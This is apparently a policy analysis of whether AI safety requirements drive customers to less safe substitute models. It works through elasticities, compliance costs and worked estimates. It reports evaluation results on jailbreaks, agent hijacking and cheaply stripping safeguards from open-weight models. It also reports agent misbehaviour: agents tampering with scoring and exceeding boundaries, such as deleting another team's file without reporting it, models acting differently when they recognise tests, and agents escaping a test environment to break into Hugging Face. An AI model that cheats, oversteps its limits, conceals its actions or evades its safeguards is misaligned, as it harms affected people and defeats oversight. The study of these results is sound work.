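The value of u₁ can be below 100% even though the requirement covers none of the substitutes, because a law's coverage usually depends on things like revenue and location, which are poor guides to safety. A developer with revenue of $100 million is exempt from the heavier duties of SB 53 whether its model is dangerous or harmless, and a foreign developer may test its models thoroughly even though no law requires it.

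Researchers can get a better estimate by testing for the particular danger that the requirement addresses. They run the test on covered models and on substitutes, in the form customers use, and weight each substitute's result by the number of departing customers who choose it.

### One model, several verdicts

The most detailed public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November, it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

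CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is useful for estimating u₁ because it includes several separate safety tests. A model's overall lag in capability is less useful because it doesn't measure whether the model is unsafe. Some of the tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Others use hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document so that an AI agent reading it will work for the attacker.

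| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that require writing code to exploit a software flaw | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often and in more detail than the American models tested |
| Publicly available hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

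Every unfiltered copy of GLM-5.2 would be unsafe under a requirement that models refuse to write exploits, but safe under a requirement that agents resist publicly known hijacking attacks. A single value of u₁ for "Chinese models" or "open-weight models" therefore makes no sense until someone specifies the requirement.

Some of these tests are also small. A model that refused a quarter of all exploit-writing tasks would have about a 6% chance of refusing none in a test of ten. The GLM-5.2 result is still convincing, because CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), saw the same behaviour in another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

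### Closed models that cheat more than open ones

Covered models can fail safety tests too. On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

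| Closed model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst of the 20 models tested for cheating, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A customer who switched to one of those open-weight models would therefore get an agent that cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash but far more than GPT-6.2 Astra.

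Poor results for closed models raise u₀, the share of covered systems that would be unsafe without the requirement. They don't change u₁, because they don't make the substitutes any safer. Suppose a law allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs, and that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together made up 20% of covered use. If only those two failed, u₀ would be 20%. The ranges given earlier for a 10% tax imply that at most 3.5% of covered systems would move to substitutes, so the requirement would reduce the number of unsafe systems even if every substitute failed the test.

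The result depends on where the law sets the limit. If the limit were 5% instead of 10%, Gemini 4 Neon would fail as well. The result also depends on the kind of danger, because an agent's habit of deleting other people's files is weak evidence of whether it would help someone make nerve gas. In the separate weapons tests in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt got past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards against chemical weapons 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

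Cheating on small tasks might still be a warning of worse to come, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Research that Anthropic published in August offers some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways (InternetUA).

AISI used a different test for cheating and got different rates. The models had to find a hidden piece of text in a hacking exercise without breaking its rules. Across 475 runs per model, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the limit were 10%, only the two Anthropic models would pass. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating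 may have missed some cases.

All five of those models are closed. The security firm Irregular found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 cheated and broke instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). But Irregular used its own tests, so nobody can rank its results alongside AISI's.

Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous behaviour may appear only after release. If the most advanced models are best at recognising tests, and most of them are covered, the tests will make covered systems look safer relative to substitutes than they are.

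### What the customer actually runs

CAISI tested the American models through their developers' APIs, with the same filters that the public gets, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, with no filters beyond the models' own training. CAISI notes that testing the Chinese models through their developers' APIs, or those of other hosts, might have given different results.

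This comparison is fair for a company that would leave an American API and run the bare model in-house. It is less fair for the larger number of customers who would rent the model from a host or buy access from its developer, because the host or developer can add its own safeguards.

Z.ai promised to do so with GLM-5.3. The model came out on 14 August 2026, but Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security checks. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. They quoted an observer who believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

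The safeguards don't seem to have been strong. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their usual safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so these figures need independent confirmation, though they fit with what CAISI found for the previous model.

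Any organisation that runs GLM-5.2 itself has to provide the access controls, activity logs, monitoring and testing that a closed developer would otherwise handle, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Some will skip this work, but businesses have their own reasons to do it. A bank that lets an agent read customers' emails would lose money if somebody hijacked the agent, and the EU's revised product liability rules can apply to companies that deploy modified models (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The incentive is weaker when the victims would be strangers. A company has little to lose if an employee uses the model to attack someone else's network.

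The next table uses invented numbers to show how much these safeguards could matter. The test is whether a system refuses to write exploits.

| Where 100 departing systems go | Systems | Share that fails | Unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that filters requests | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Host that doesn't filter | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| In-house | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 45% | 45 |

All 100 systems could use the same weights. Someone who tested only the bare model would then estimate u₁ at 100%, although it is 45% in this example. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many hosts filter requests for dangerous help. Such a survey would probably improve estimates of u₁ more than another test of the models.

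This average should be weighted by where the customers who leave because of the requirement go, since they may choose differently from the market as a whole. If customers leave because of a filter on biology requests, most of them will look for a host without one, so u₁ could be close to 100% even if most hosts filter.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of a closed model can quickly repair a faulty safeguard for all its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises how cheaply other people can remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. A criminal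 group or a foreign government could easily afford that. The cost may deter a teenager, at least until somebody else shares the modified model.

CAISI didn't test any models with their safeguards removed, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. A determined attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the model's failure rate against such an attacker is effectively 100%, whatever it scored with safeguards in place.

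Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often didn't detect the change. Companies that build specialised products on open-weight models, as Harvey did with Kimi K3, run this risk and would need to repeat the safety tests on their own versions.

Closed models have some of the same weakness. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's paid customisation service to undo the safety training of one of the company's models. But a developer can monitor how customers use such a service and shut it down.

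The number of altered models in circulation is unknown. Özcan and colleagues counted over 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in July 2025. Gomes puts the total for that year at more than two million public models of all kinds, including a growing number that users had adapted from earlier ones. Neither figure shows how many had lost their safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says users can rename an adapted model and build it into other products without mentioning where it came from. Even a reliable count of altered models wouldn't give u₁, because most files on a sharing site get very little use.

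Published weights also have safety benefits. Outsiders can inspect and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. A customer who keeps a downloaded copy also knows that it won't change unexpectedly.

Open-weight models can also help with defence. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after the safeguards on American models interfered with the work. If a requirement obliged models to refuse such work, Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 would count as an unsafe system, even though the company was using it to investigate a crime.

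### How much a switch changes

The marginal risk of an AI system is the harm it makes possible beyond what the same person could do with other available tools. Anthropic relied on this idea in its response to the government order that took Fable 5 off the market in June. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

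Anthropic gave the same problems to other models and reported that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was no more dangerous than others. But if the finding is right, people who lost access to Fable 5 could still find those flaws with other models, and blocking the technique gave the public little extra protection while imposing a tax on harmless coding requests.

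Anthropic has since proposed that developers rate each jailbreak partly by its "capability gain", which is low if weaker, widely available tools would do the same job. A regulator could apply the same standard to a safety requirement. If substitutes already offer an ability, requiring developers to block it mostly moves customers to those substitutes.

Outside tests also suggest that the ability to find flaws is no longer rare. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep each found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks or discovering flaws. Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder, and the gap on that task was much wider in July. The next table shows scores on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Google's Chrome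 browser and awards partial credit for each stage of an exploit. The figures come from CAISI and, for Kimi K3, from UK AISI and CAISI.

| Model | Type | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21% |

Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the best American models at the time of Kimi K3's release averaged 76.2%. They gained complete control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, they completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no defenders.

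The testers had switched off the filters on the American models to measure what they could do, so an ordinary customer gets less help from them than these scores suggest. Suppose that filters block a share b of an attacker's requests. Kimi K3 then becomes the more useful tool if

32.2 > (1 − b) × 76.2

which is true when b exceeds 58%. Partial credit on a test isn't the same as success in the real world, and attackers can rephrase a request that a filter has blocked, so 58% is only a rough guide. For taking complete control of a target, Kimi K3 scored zero, so even a leaky American model would have been more useful.

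A requirement that made filters strong enough to drive attackers to Kimi K3 would therefore still have done some good, because attackers would have switched from a tool that scores 76% to one that scores 32%. The plain count stays the same, but the severity-weighted total falls because h₁ is smaller than the harm from the system the attackers gave up.

That advantage lasts only as long as the gap does, and GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap within weeks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues compared it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Irregular was more reserved. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular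 had seen from an open model but still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A single release can make a comparison of marginal risk out of date, so an estimate should use the best substitute available at the time.

An attacker may not need the best model. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Nobody has shown that the attacker chose DeepSeek because of safeguards on American models, but the case is a reason not to set h₁ close to zero just because a substitute is less capable than the best models.

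Most customers have no interest in exploits. If a translation agency switches from GPT-5.6 to Kimi K3, the count of unsafe systems may rise by one, because Kimi K3 fails a test of whether it will write exploits. The risk to the public hardly changes, since the agency will only ask it to translate. For such a customer, switching matters more if the safety requirement concerns cheating or hijacking and the model works as an agent with access to files and email, because those failures can occur without anyone intending harm.

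A few uses can account for most of the added harm. Suppose that 1,000 customers switch, 990 for routine work and ten to work on exploits or viruses. If each routine switch adds $10 a year in expected harm and each of the ten adds $100,000, the ten account for 99% of the increase. Some of the ten will be defenders like Hugging Face, whose switch may reduce harm, so an average for the ten could be badly wrong. It would be worth identifying them before refining the estimate for the other 990.

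## Working through an estimate

Suppose a law requires AI developers to block requests for help with software exploits and dangerous biology, and to test and document their filters. The law covers 1,000 systems used by businesses. Each system is one company's use of one model for one job, and it counts as unsafe if it helps with requests the law says to block.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
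| Covered systems, R | 1,000 | Chosen for convenience |
| Share unsafe without the law, u₀ | 5% or 20% | Assumed |
| Alignment tax, t | 5%, 20% or 60% | Partly measured, partly assumed |
| Group elasticity, ε | 0.13 | Calculated from Lisk's estimates |
| | 1.0 | Measured between hosts of the same model, rounded |
| | 1.9 | Measured for one discounted model |
| Diversion share, d | 50% | Assumed, at the top of the plausible range |
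| Share of substitutes that are unsafe, u₁ | 60% | Assumed |

Only the 0.13 figure describes what happens when all covered systems become more expensive together. The confidence interval for Lisk's price coefficient implies a range of about 0.09 to 0.17 for this figure, before allowing for errors in the model itself. Aubakirova and colleagues found a weaker relationship across all models on OpenRouter, where a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. That comparison doesn't adjust for quality, so it probably understates the effect of price.

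The other two elasticities describe responses to one seller's price, so using them here is deliberately pessimistic. The elasticity of 1.9 comes from the discount on OpenAI's Terra model. Allowing for the growth in use of the undiscounted Sol model lowers it to about 1.8, which makes little difference.

### Adding up the tax

The three levels of tax represent three ways in which developers might comply.

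| Part of the tax | Efficient filter | Older filter | Older, very broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter losses | 3% | 5% | 33% |
| Computing overhead | 1% | 12% | 12% |
| Compliance cost | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| Total | 5% | 20% | 60% |

To estimate the filter losses, we assume that an answered request is worth twice its price to the customer. With the efficient filter, one request in ten falls back to a model that costs half as much and whose answers are worth 40% less, so the loss is 0.10 × (2 × 0.4 − 0.5), or 3% of the full price. The older filter refuses 5% of requests outright and the very broad one refuses a third. Each refusal costs the customer one full price, so the losses are 5% and about 33%.

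The 40% is probably too high for general work. Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on an index of model intelligence went with a 3.9% higher price. On that scale, a model worth 40% less would score about 13 points lower, but Opus 5 scores about the same as Fable 5 on a more recent version of the index. The 3.9% can also be used to price reasoning ability lost in safety training. A loss of two points would add about 8% to the tax, but this example doesn't include any such loss.

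The figures for computing overhead come from Anthropic's filters. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for AI models, cites Anthropic's estimate that its newer filter takes roughly 1% of computing. The original filter took 23.7%, which would be 12% of the price, assuming computing accounts for half of what customers pay. Complying with a law that also required developers to monitor agents could cost more than running the newer filter. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools and describes the computing cost as significant.

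*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* gives an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance costs about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards for each high-risk system. Setting aside $300,000 a year would cover the first three years. That is 1% of revenue for a product earning $30 million a year, 3% at $10 million and 15% at $2 million. The estimate concerns applications such as hiring software, so it is only a stand-in for the cost of documenting a filter. For a developer of Anthropic's size, the compliance share would round to zero, and the efficient filter's total tax would be about 4%.

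### One case, step by step

Take the 20% tax, an elasticity of 1.0, and a market in which 5% of covered systems would be unsafe without the law.

1. Customers abandon 1 − 1/1.2 of the covered systems, which is 16.7%, or 167 systems.
2. They replace half of those, about 83, with substitutes. For the rest, they stop using AI.
3. Of the 83 substitutes, 60% are unsafe, which adds 50 unsafe systems.
4. Inside the law's reach, the 50 systems that would have been unsafe either pass the test or go out of use.
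5. The net change is 50 − 50, or zero.

The law has made every remaining covered system safe, but the total number of unsafe systems hasn't changed. The break-even tax for these inputs is therefore 20%.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other combinations. A negative number means that the law reduces the number of unsafe systems.

| Unsafe without the law | Tax | Elasticity 0.13 | Elasticity 1.0 | Elasticity 1.9 |
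|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | −48 | −36 | −23 |
| 5% | 20% | −43 | 0 | +38 |
| 5% | 60% | −32 | +63 | +127 |
| 5% | Break-even tax | about 300% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | −198 | −186 | −173 |
| 20% | 20% | −193 | −150 | −112 |
| 20% | 60% | −182 | −87 | −23 |
| 20% | Break-even tax | none that is realistic | 200% | 78% |

The share of covered systems that would otherwise be unsafe affects the result more than the tax does, unless customers are extremely sensitive to price. Raising that share from 5% to 20% lowers every result by 150 systems. Raising the tax from 5% to 60% increases the result by 16 systems at the lowest elasticity, 98 at the middle one and 151 at the highest.

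With these inputs, no tax could make the law backfire if the initial unsafe share were at least 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Below 30%, the break-even tax depends heavily on the elasticity. With an initial unsafe share of 5%, it could be anywhere from about 190% to 750% because of the uncertainty in Lisk's price coefficient alone. If the diversion share were 18%, as Lisk's model implies, instead of 50%, the break-even tax at the lowest elasticity would rise from about 300% to over 10,000%.

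### Losses concentrated on a few users

The step-by-step case spreads the older filter's losses evenly over all 1,000 systems, but real losses can be very uneven. Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on every task in one benchmark, ProgramBench, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Compliance costs are also uneven. *Risky Business Safe Bets*, appliedAI Institute's study of AI start-ups, finds that the burden of the EU's AI Act falls mainly on certain industries and business functions.

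Suppose the filter refuses half of requests on 100 biology and security systems and none on the other 900. It still refuses 5% of requests overall, so the average tax is still 20%, but the tax is now 65% for the 100 affected systems and 15% for the others.

| Tax and customers' response | Systems abandoned | Unsafe substitutes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even tax, elasticity of 1.0 | 167 | 50 | 0 |
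| Concentrated tax, elasticity of 1.0 | 157 | 47 | −3 |
| Even tax, customers leave only above 25% | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Concentrated tax, customers leave only above 25% | 100 | 30 | −20 |
| As above, but 80% choose substitutes, all unsafe | 100 | 80 | +30 |

As with the biology firms earlier, concentrating the losses makes much difference only if customers tolerate a small loss but leave over a large one. The last row is the most worrying, and it plausibly describes companies that leave because they want to escape the filter itself. In that case, the law drives away fewer systems than in the first row but leaves more unsafe ones in use.

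The affected firms may lose more than 65%. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before the model writes anything. If the prompt is half of the usual bill, each refusal costs the customer the equivalent of 1.5 times the price, which raises the tax on such a system from 65% to 90%.

Some parts of the alignment tax are impossible to express as a percentage. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all business traffic on the model for 30 days to look for attacks. A company that has promised its clients not to let anyone store their data may have to stop using the model, however good it is.

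### Displaced users who are more dangerous

With the 20% tax, an elasticity of 0.13 and an initial unsafe share of 5%, customers abandon 23 systems and replace seven of them with unsafe substitutes, so the number of unsafe systems falls from 50 to seven. If each of those seven can do ten times as much harm as an ordinary unsafe system, total harm could rise or fall, depending on what the seven customers used before.

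The operators who switch to unsafe systems might have been using safe systems covered by the law. Perhaps they run public chatbots, each with ten times the usual number of people who might misuse it, and they switch to save money. In that case, the law removes 50 units of harm and adds 70, so harm rises by 20 units even though the number of unsafe systems falls by 43. Harm would rise whenever these chatbots were more than about seven times as dangerous as the average system.

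Alternatively, the seven might be attackers who were already using unsafe covered systems. Before the law, they caused 70 units of harm and the other 43 unsafe systems caused 43, for a total of 113. Afterwards, the attackers still cause 70 units, or less if their new models are weaker, so harm falls by at least 38%. Counting these users as ten times more dangerous only after they switch would be a mistake, because it would make this fall look like an increase.

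It may be hard to tell which description fits those who are leaving. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research. An estimate should therefore include both calculations unless there is good evidence about who is leaving.

### A checklist of errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using one product's elasticity for all covered systems | Most of the predicted departures are to other covered systems |
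| Treating a trend as a response to the law | The change began before the law, or is just as large among unaffected customers |
| Counting tokens as systems | Token counts rise while the number of customers or jobs falls, or the diversion share exceeds 100% |
| Ignoring new entrants | Use of the listed substitutes falls while total use of substitutes rises |

Using the wrong elasticity can change the estimate greatly. At a 20% tax, Terra's elasticity of 1.9 implies that customers will abandon 293 of the 1,000 systems, while the group elasticity of 0.13 implies 23. If most of the 293 would go to Anthropic or Google, and the law covers those companies too, the higher figure mostly consists of customers who stay within the covered group.

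The market is changing so quickly that trends can seriously distort an estimate of a law's effect. Closed models handled 79% of the tokens in Lisk's sample, which ended in February 2026. By mid-2026, they handled only 30.9% of the tokens that Tunguz could assign to a known open or closed model. If a law had taken effect in March, anyone who simply compared the two figures would have attributed the whole drop to it.

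The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 has already led to a mistake of this kind. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's prompt tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of 9–15 June to 17.6% in the week of 23–29 June. Over the same period, the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

Its daily figures suggest otherwise. GLM-5.1 was already on sale when Fable 5 disappeared on 12 June, but customers used it less over the next three days than they had before, though two of those days were a weekend. Its use jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Anthropic's weekly volume also fell by only 0.32 trillion tokens, while GLM's grew by roughly 1.8 trillion. Even if all the tokens Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, they would account for less than a fifth of GLM's growth. Anthropic still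 handled more tokens in late June than in the week before it released Fable 5, so its share fell partly because the market was growing.

The same article shows why tokens are a poor measure of the number of systems. GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. When a company moves one job from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5's count falls by 16,000 and GLM-5.2's rises by 42,000, which looks like a diversion share of over 260%. Token counts can also hide the loss of customers. Token use of Terra and Luna rose after their discount ended, yet only 18% of the customers who had used them during the discount matched or exceeded their earlier pace, according to OpenRouter.

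New entrants can bias an estimate in either direction. An analyst who tracked only the GLM model on sale in early June would have seen its use fall by half, from 63 billion tokens a day to about 30 billion. But customers had moved to GLM-5.2, and total use of GLM models had risen fivefold. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, so a list of substitutes made in January would have missed at least 63 of the hosts available in December. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of attributing all of a new model's customers to the law, when many would have tried it anyway.

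### What to measure before and after

| Input | Before the law takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems, R | Count the jobs that businesses give to covered models | Repeat the count for the same businesses |
| Initial unsafe share, u₀ | Run the law's safety test on a random sample | Test the systems that remain, to check compliance |
| Tax, t | Save a sample of requests and record prices | Run the new filter on the saved requests; collect actual compliance bills |
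| Elasticity, ε | Record how use responds when several developers change prices together | Compare departures among heavily and lightly taxed customers |
| Diversion share, d | Record which model and host each job uses | Find out what replaced each abandoned system |
| Unsafe share of substitutes, u₁ | Test the leading substitutes as hosts actually serve them | Test the ones that departing customers chose, including new entrants |

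Analysts should measure the initial unsafe share first, because they can't measure it properly once developers have changed their models to comply. A moderate sample is enough. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen systems fail the test, the true share is probably between 3.7% and 6.3%. At an elasticity of 1.0, the break-even tax is then between about 14% and 27%.

The count of covered systems also needs checking, since official forecasts can be wrong. The appliedAI Institute found that the share of AI start-ups with high-risk systems was significantly larger than the European Commission had assumed.

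Estimating the diversion share requires much more data. If a 20% tax drives away 23 systems out of 1,000, and half of their customers choose substitutes, the margin of error on that share is about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 380 departures, which would require a sample of more than 16,000 systems. It would be cheaper to oversample the customers most likely to leave, such as biology and security firms, and then weight the results to match the whole market.

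Both samples also need a comparison group that the law barely affects, such as translation companies that had been adopting open-weight models at about the same rate as the biology firms. Researchers should record the date of every major launch and price change.

Companies may not always know which model they are using, especially if they buy AI through another firm's product. *KBF* (2026) describes a way to check from the outside by asking questions near the limits of what a particular model knows. In tests on 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that a seller might have an economic reason to make, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67. At that price, a regulator could check 1,000 systems every month for about $8,000 a year, if the companies allowed it. If a check showed that the model had changed, the regulator could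 ask the company what it switched to and why.

The monthly checks should continue for at least two years, so that they also pick up customers who are slow to switch.

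## Choosing rules that push fewer users away

In the step-by-step example, a 20% tax left the number of unsafe systems unchanged because the law added 50 outside its reach and removed 50 within it. Lawmakers can reduce the number by changing any of the terms in R · (λ·d·u₁ − u₀). The table changes one term at a time and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Change to the example | Term | Net change in unsafe systems |
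|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| Cut the tax from 20% to 5% | λ | −36 |
| Halve the share of departing customers who choose substitutes | d | −25 |
| Halve the share of substitutes that are unsafe | u₁ | −25 |
| Apply the law where 20% of covered systems are unsafe, not 5% | u₀ | −150 |

Some of these changes are easier to make than others, because a legislature can decide which systems a law covers but can't order customers to stop looking for alternatives.

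### Cheaper ways to comply

Shared testing standards let a developer test a model once and give the results to several governments. Compliance costs are already a tiny share of a frontier developer's revenue, so it would save little, but a small developer could save a lot. If a small developer's $1.5 million compliance budget is 15% of its revenue, a second country with its own equally expensive tests would raise its alignment tax to 30% of revenue.

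Large developers would mainly save time. Under the earlier method based on falling prices, one 30-day review is equivalent to a price rise of about 9%, and two in a row to about 19%. Both figures are probably too high, but a joint review would still roughly halve the equivalent price rise.

British and American government testers have already shared one test of this kind, publishing a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The assessment covered only hacking, and its overall score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so a full safety review would take longer. Shared standards can also go wrong if countries settle on the weakest version they will all accept, or if developers tune their models to a test that never changes.

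Public funding of safety research lowers the tax by making safeguards cheaper. Anthropic's filters became far cheaper to run within a year, which shows how much research can achieve. But Anthropic paid for that work itself, so it isn't evidence that public money would have produced the same result, or the same result sooner. Governments would do best to fund research on problems that developers neglect and require researchers to publish their methods. Hosts of open-weight models could then use those methods too, which would lower u₁ as well as the tax. A grant to a single developer is riskier, because in the model by Jensen and colleagues a small subsidy often intensifies the race.

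Cheaper compliance matters most when customers are sensitive to price. With an elasticity of 1.9, cutting the tax from 20% to 5% changes the result from 38 more unsafe systems to 23 fewer. With an elasticity of 0.13, the same cut reduces the number of unsafe systems by only five.

### Access for vetted users

Filters harm biology and security firms most, and a developer can reduce this harm by verifying their identity and loosening the filter for those it approves. Anthropic runs two such programs. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life sciences professionals access to Claude models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology. Security teams can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which covers Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

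The earlier example with concentrated losses shows how much this could help. There, 100 biology and security systems left, 80 of them for unsafe substitutes, and the law removed 50 unsafe systems elsewhere. Let v be the share of the 100 whose operators get vetted access and therefore stay. The net change is

80 · (1 − v) − 50

Without vetting, the law adds 30 unsafe systems. With vetting, it doesn't change the number if 37.5% of the affected operators get access, and it reduces it by 34 if 80% do.

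This calculation counts a vetted system as safe, even though the system answers requests that the ordinary filter blocks. If the law's test were the same for every user, all 80 vetted systems would count as unsafe, and the total would rise by 46. A law that allows vetted access therefore needs a test that depends on who the user is. Such a test is reasonable only if the vetting keeps attackers out, and an attacker could pose as a researcher or steal an approved account.

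Vetting also takes effort, and the customers who can switch most easily may have the most trouble getting vetted. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains that people who use Claude through another company's coding tool can apply only if that tool supports the programme, and even then they can't get the level called Specialized Access. A programmer in that position may be able to pick an open-weight model from that tool's menu instead.

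In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists free or reduced-price subscriptions for a year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). A discount compensates a scientist who occasionally doesn't get an answer, but not a drug company that can't use the model for its main business.

### Duties on hosts, deployers and government suppliers

A law can cover the services that departing customers switch to, instead of reducing the number who leave. Domestic hosting companies are the easiest of these to cover. In the earlier example of 100 departing customers, extending the law to hosts reduced the diversion share from 40% to 15%. But some customers would leave the hosts too. If half of the hosts' 25 customers moved abroad or ran the model themselves, the diversion share would be 27.5%.

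A duty on hosts to filter can work without changing the model's weights. A host runs the model on its own machines, so it can read the model's internal activations and use the same kind of low-compute probe as Anthropic. In the earlier table of 100 departing systems on one open-weight model, 30 were on hosts with no filter. If those hosts filtered as well as the others, the share of unsafe substitutes would fall from 45% to 18%. An estimate should count these systems as covered or as safer substitutes, but not both.

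Duties on deployers, the companies that use a model in a product or business, can cover models that run in-house. They suit dangers that arise from a particular use, such as an agent with access to patients' records. But there are far more deployers than developers, and each would pay its own fixed costs of complying. Such duties also wouldn't stop criminals, because they won't register as deployers.

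Governments can also set conditions for their suppliers. A software company that wants a federal contract may then use a compliant model for all its customers, since maintaining two versions is expensive. But governments can't tell from a finished product which model it uses. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, identifies third-party products as a major tracking problem. Tests that identify a model from its answers cost under a dollar per audit and could help if suppliers allow them.

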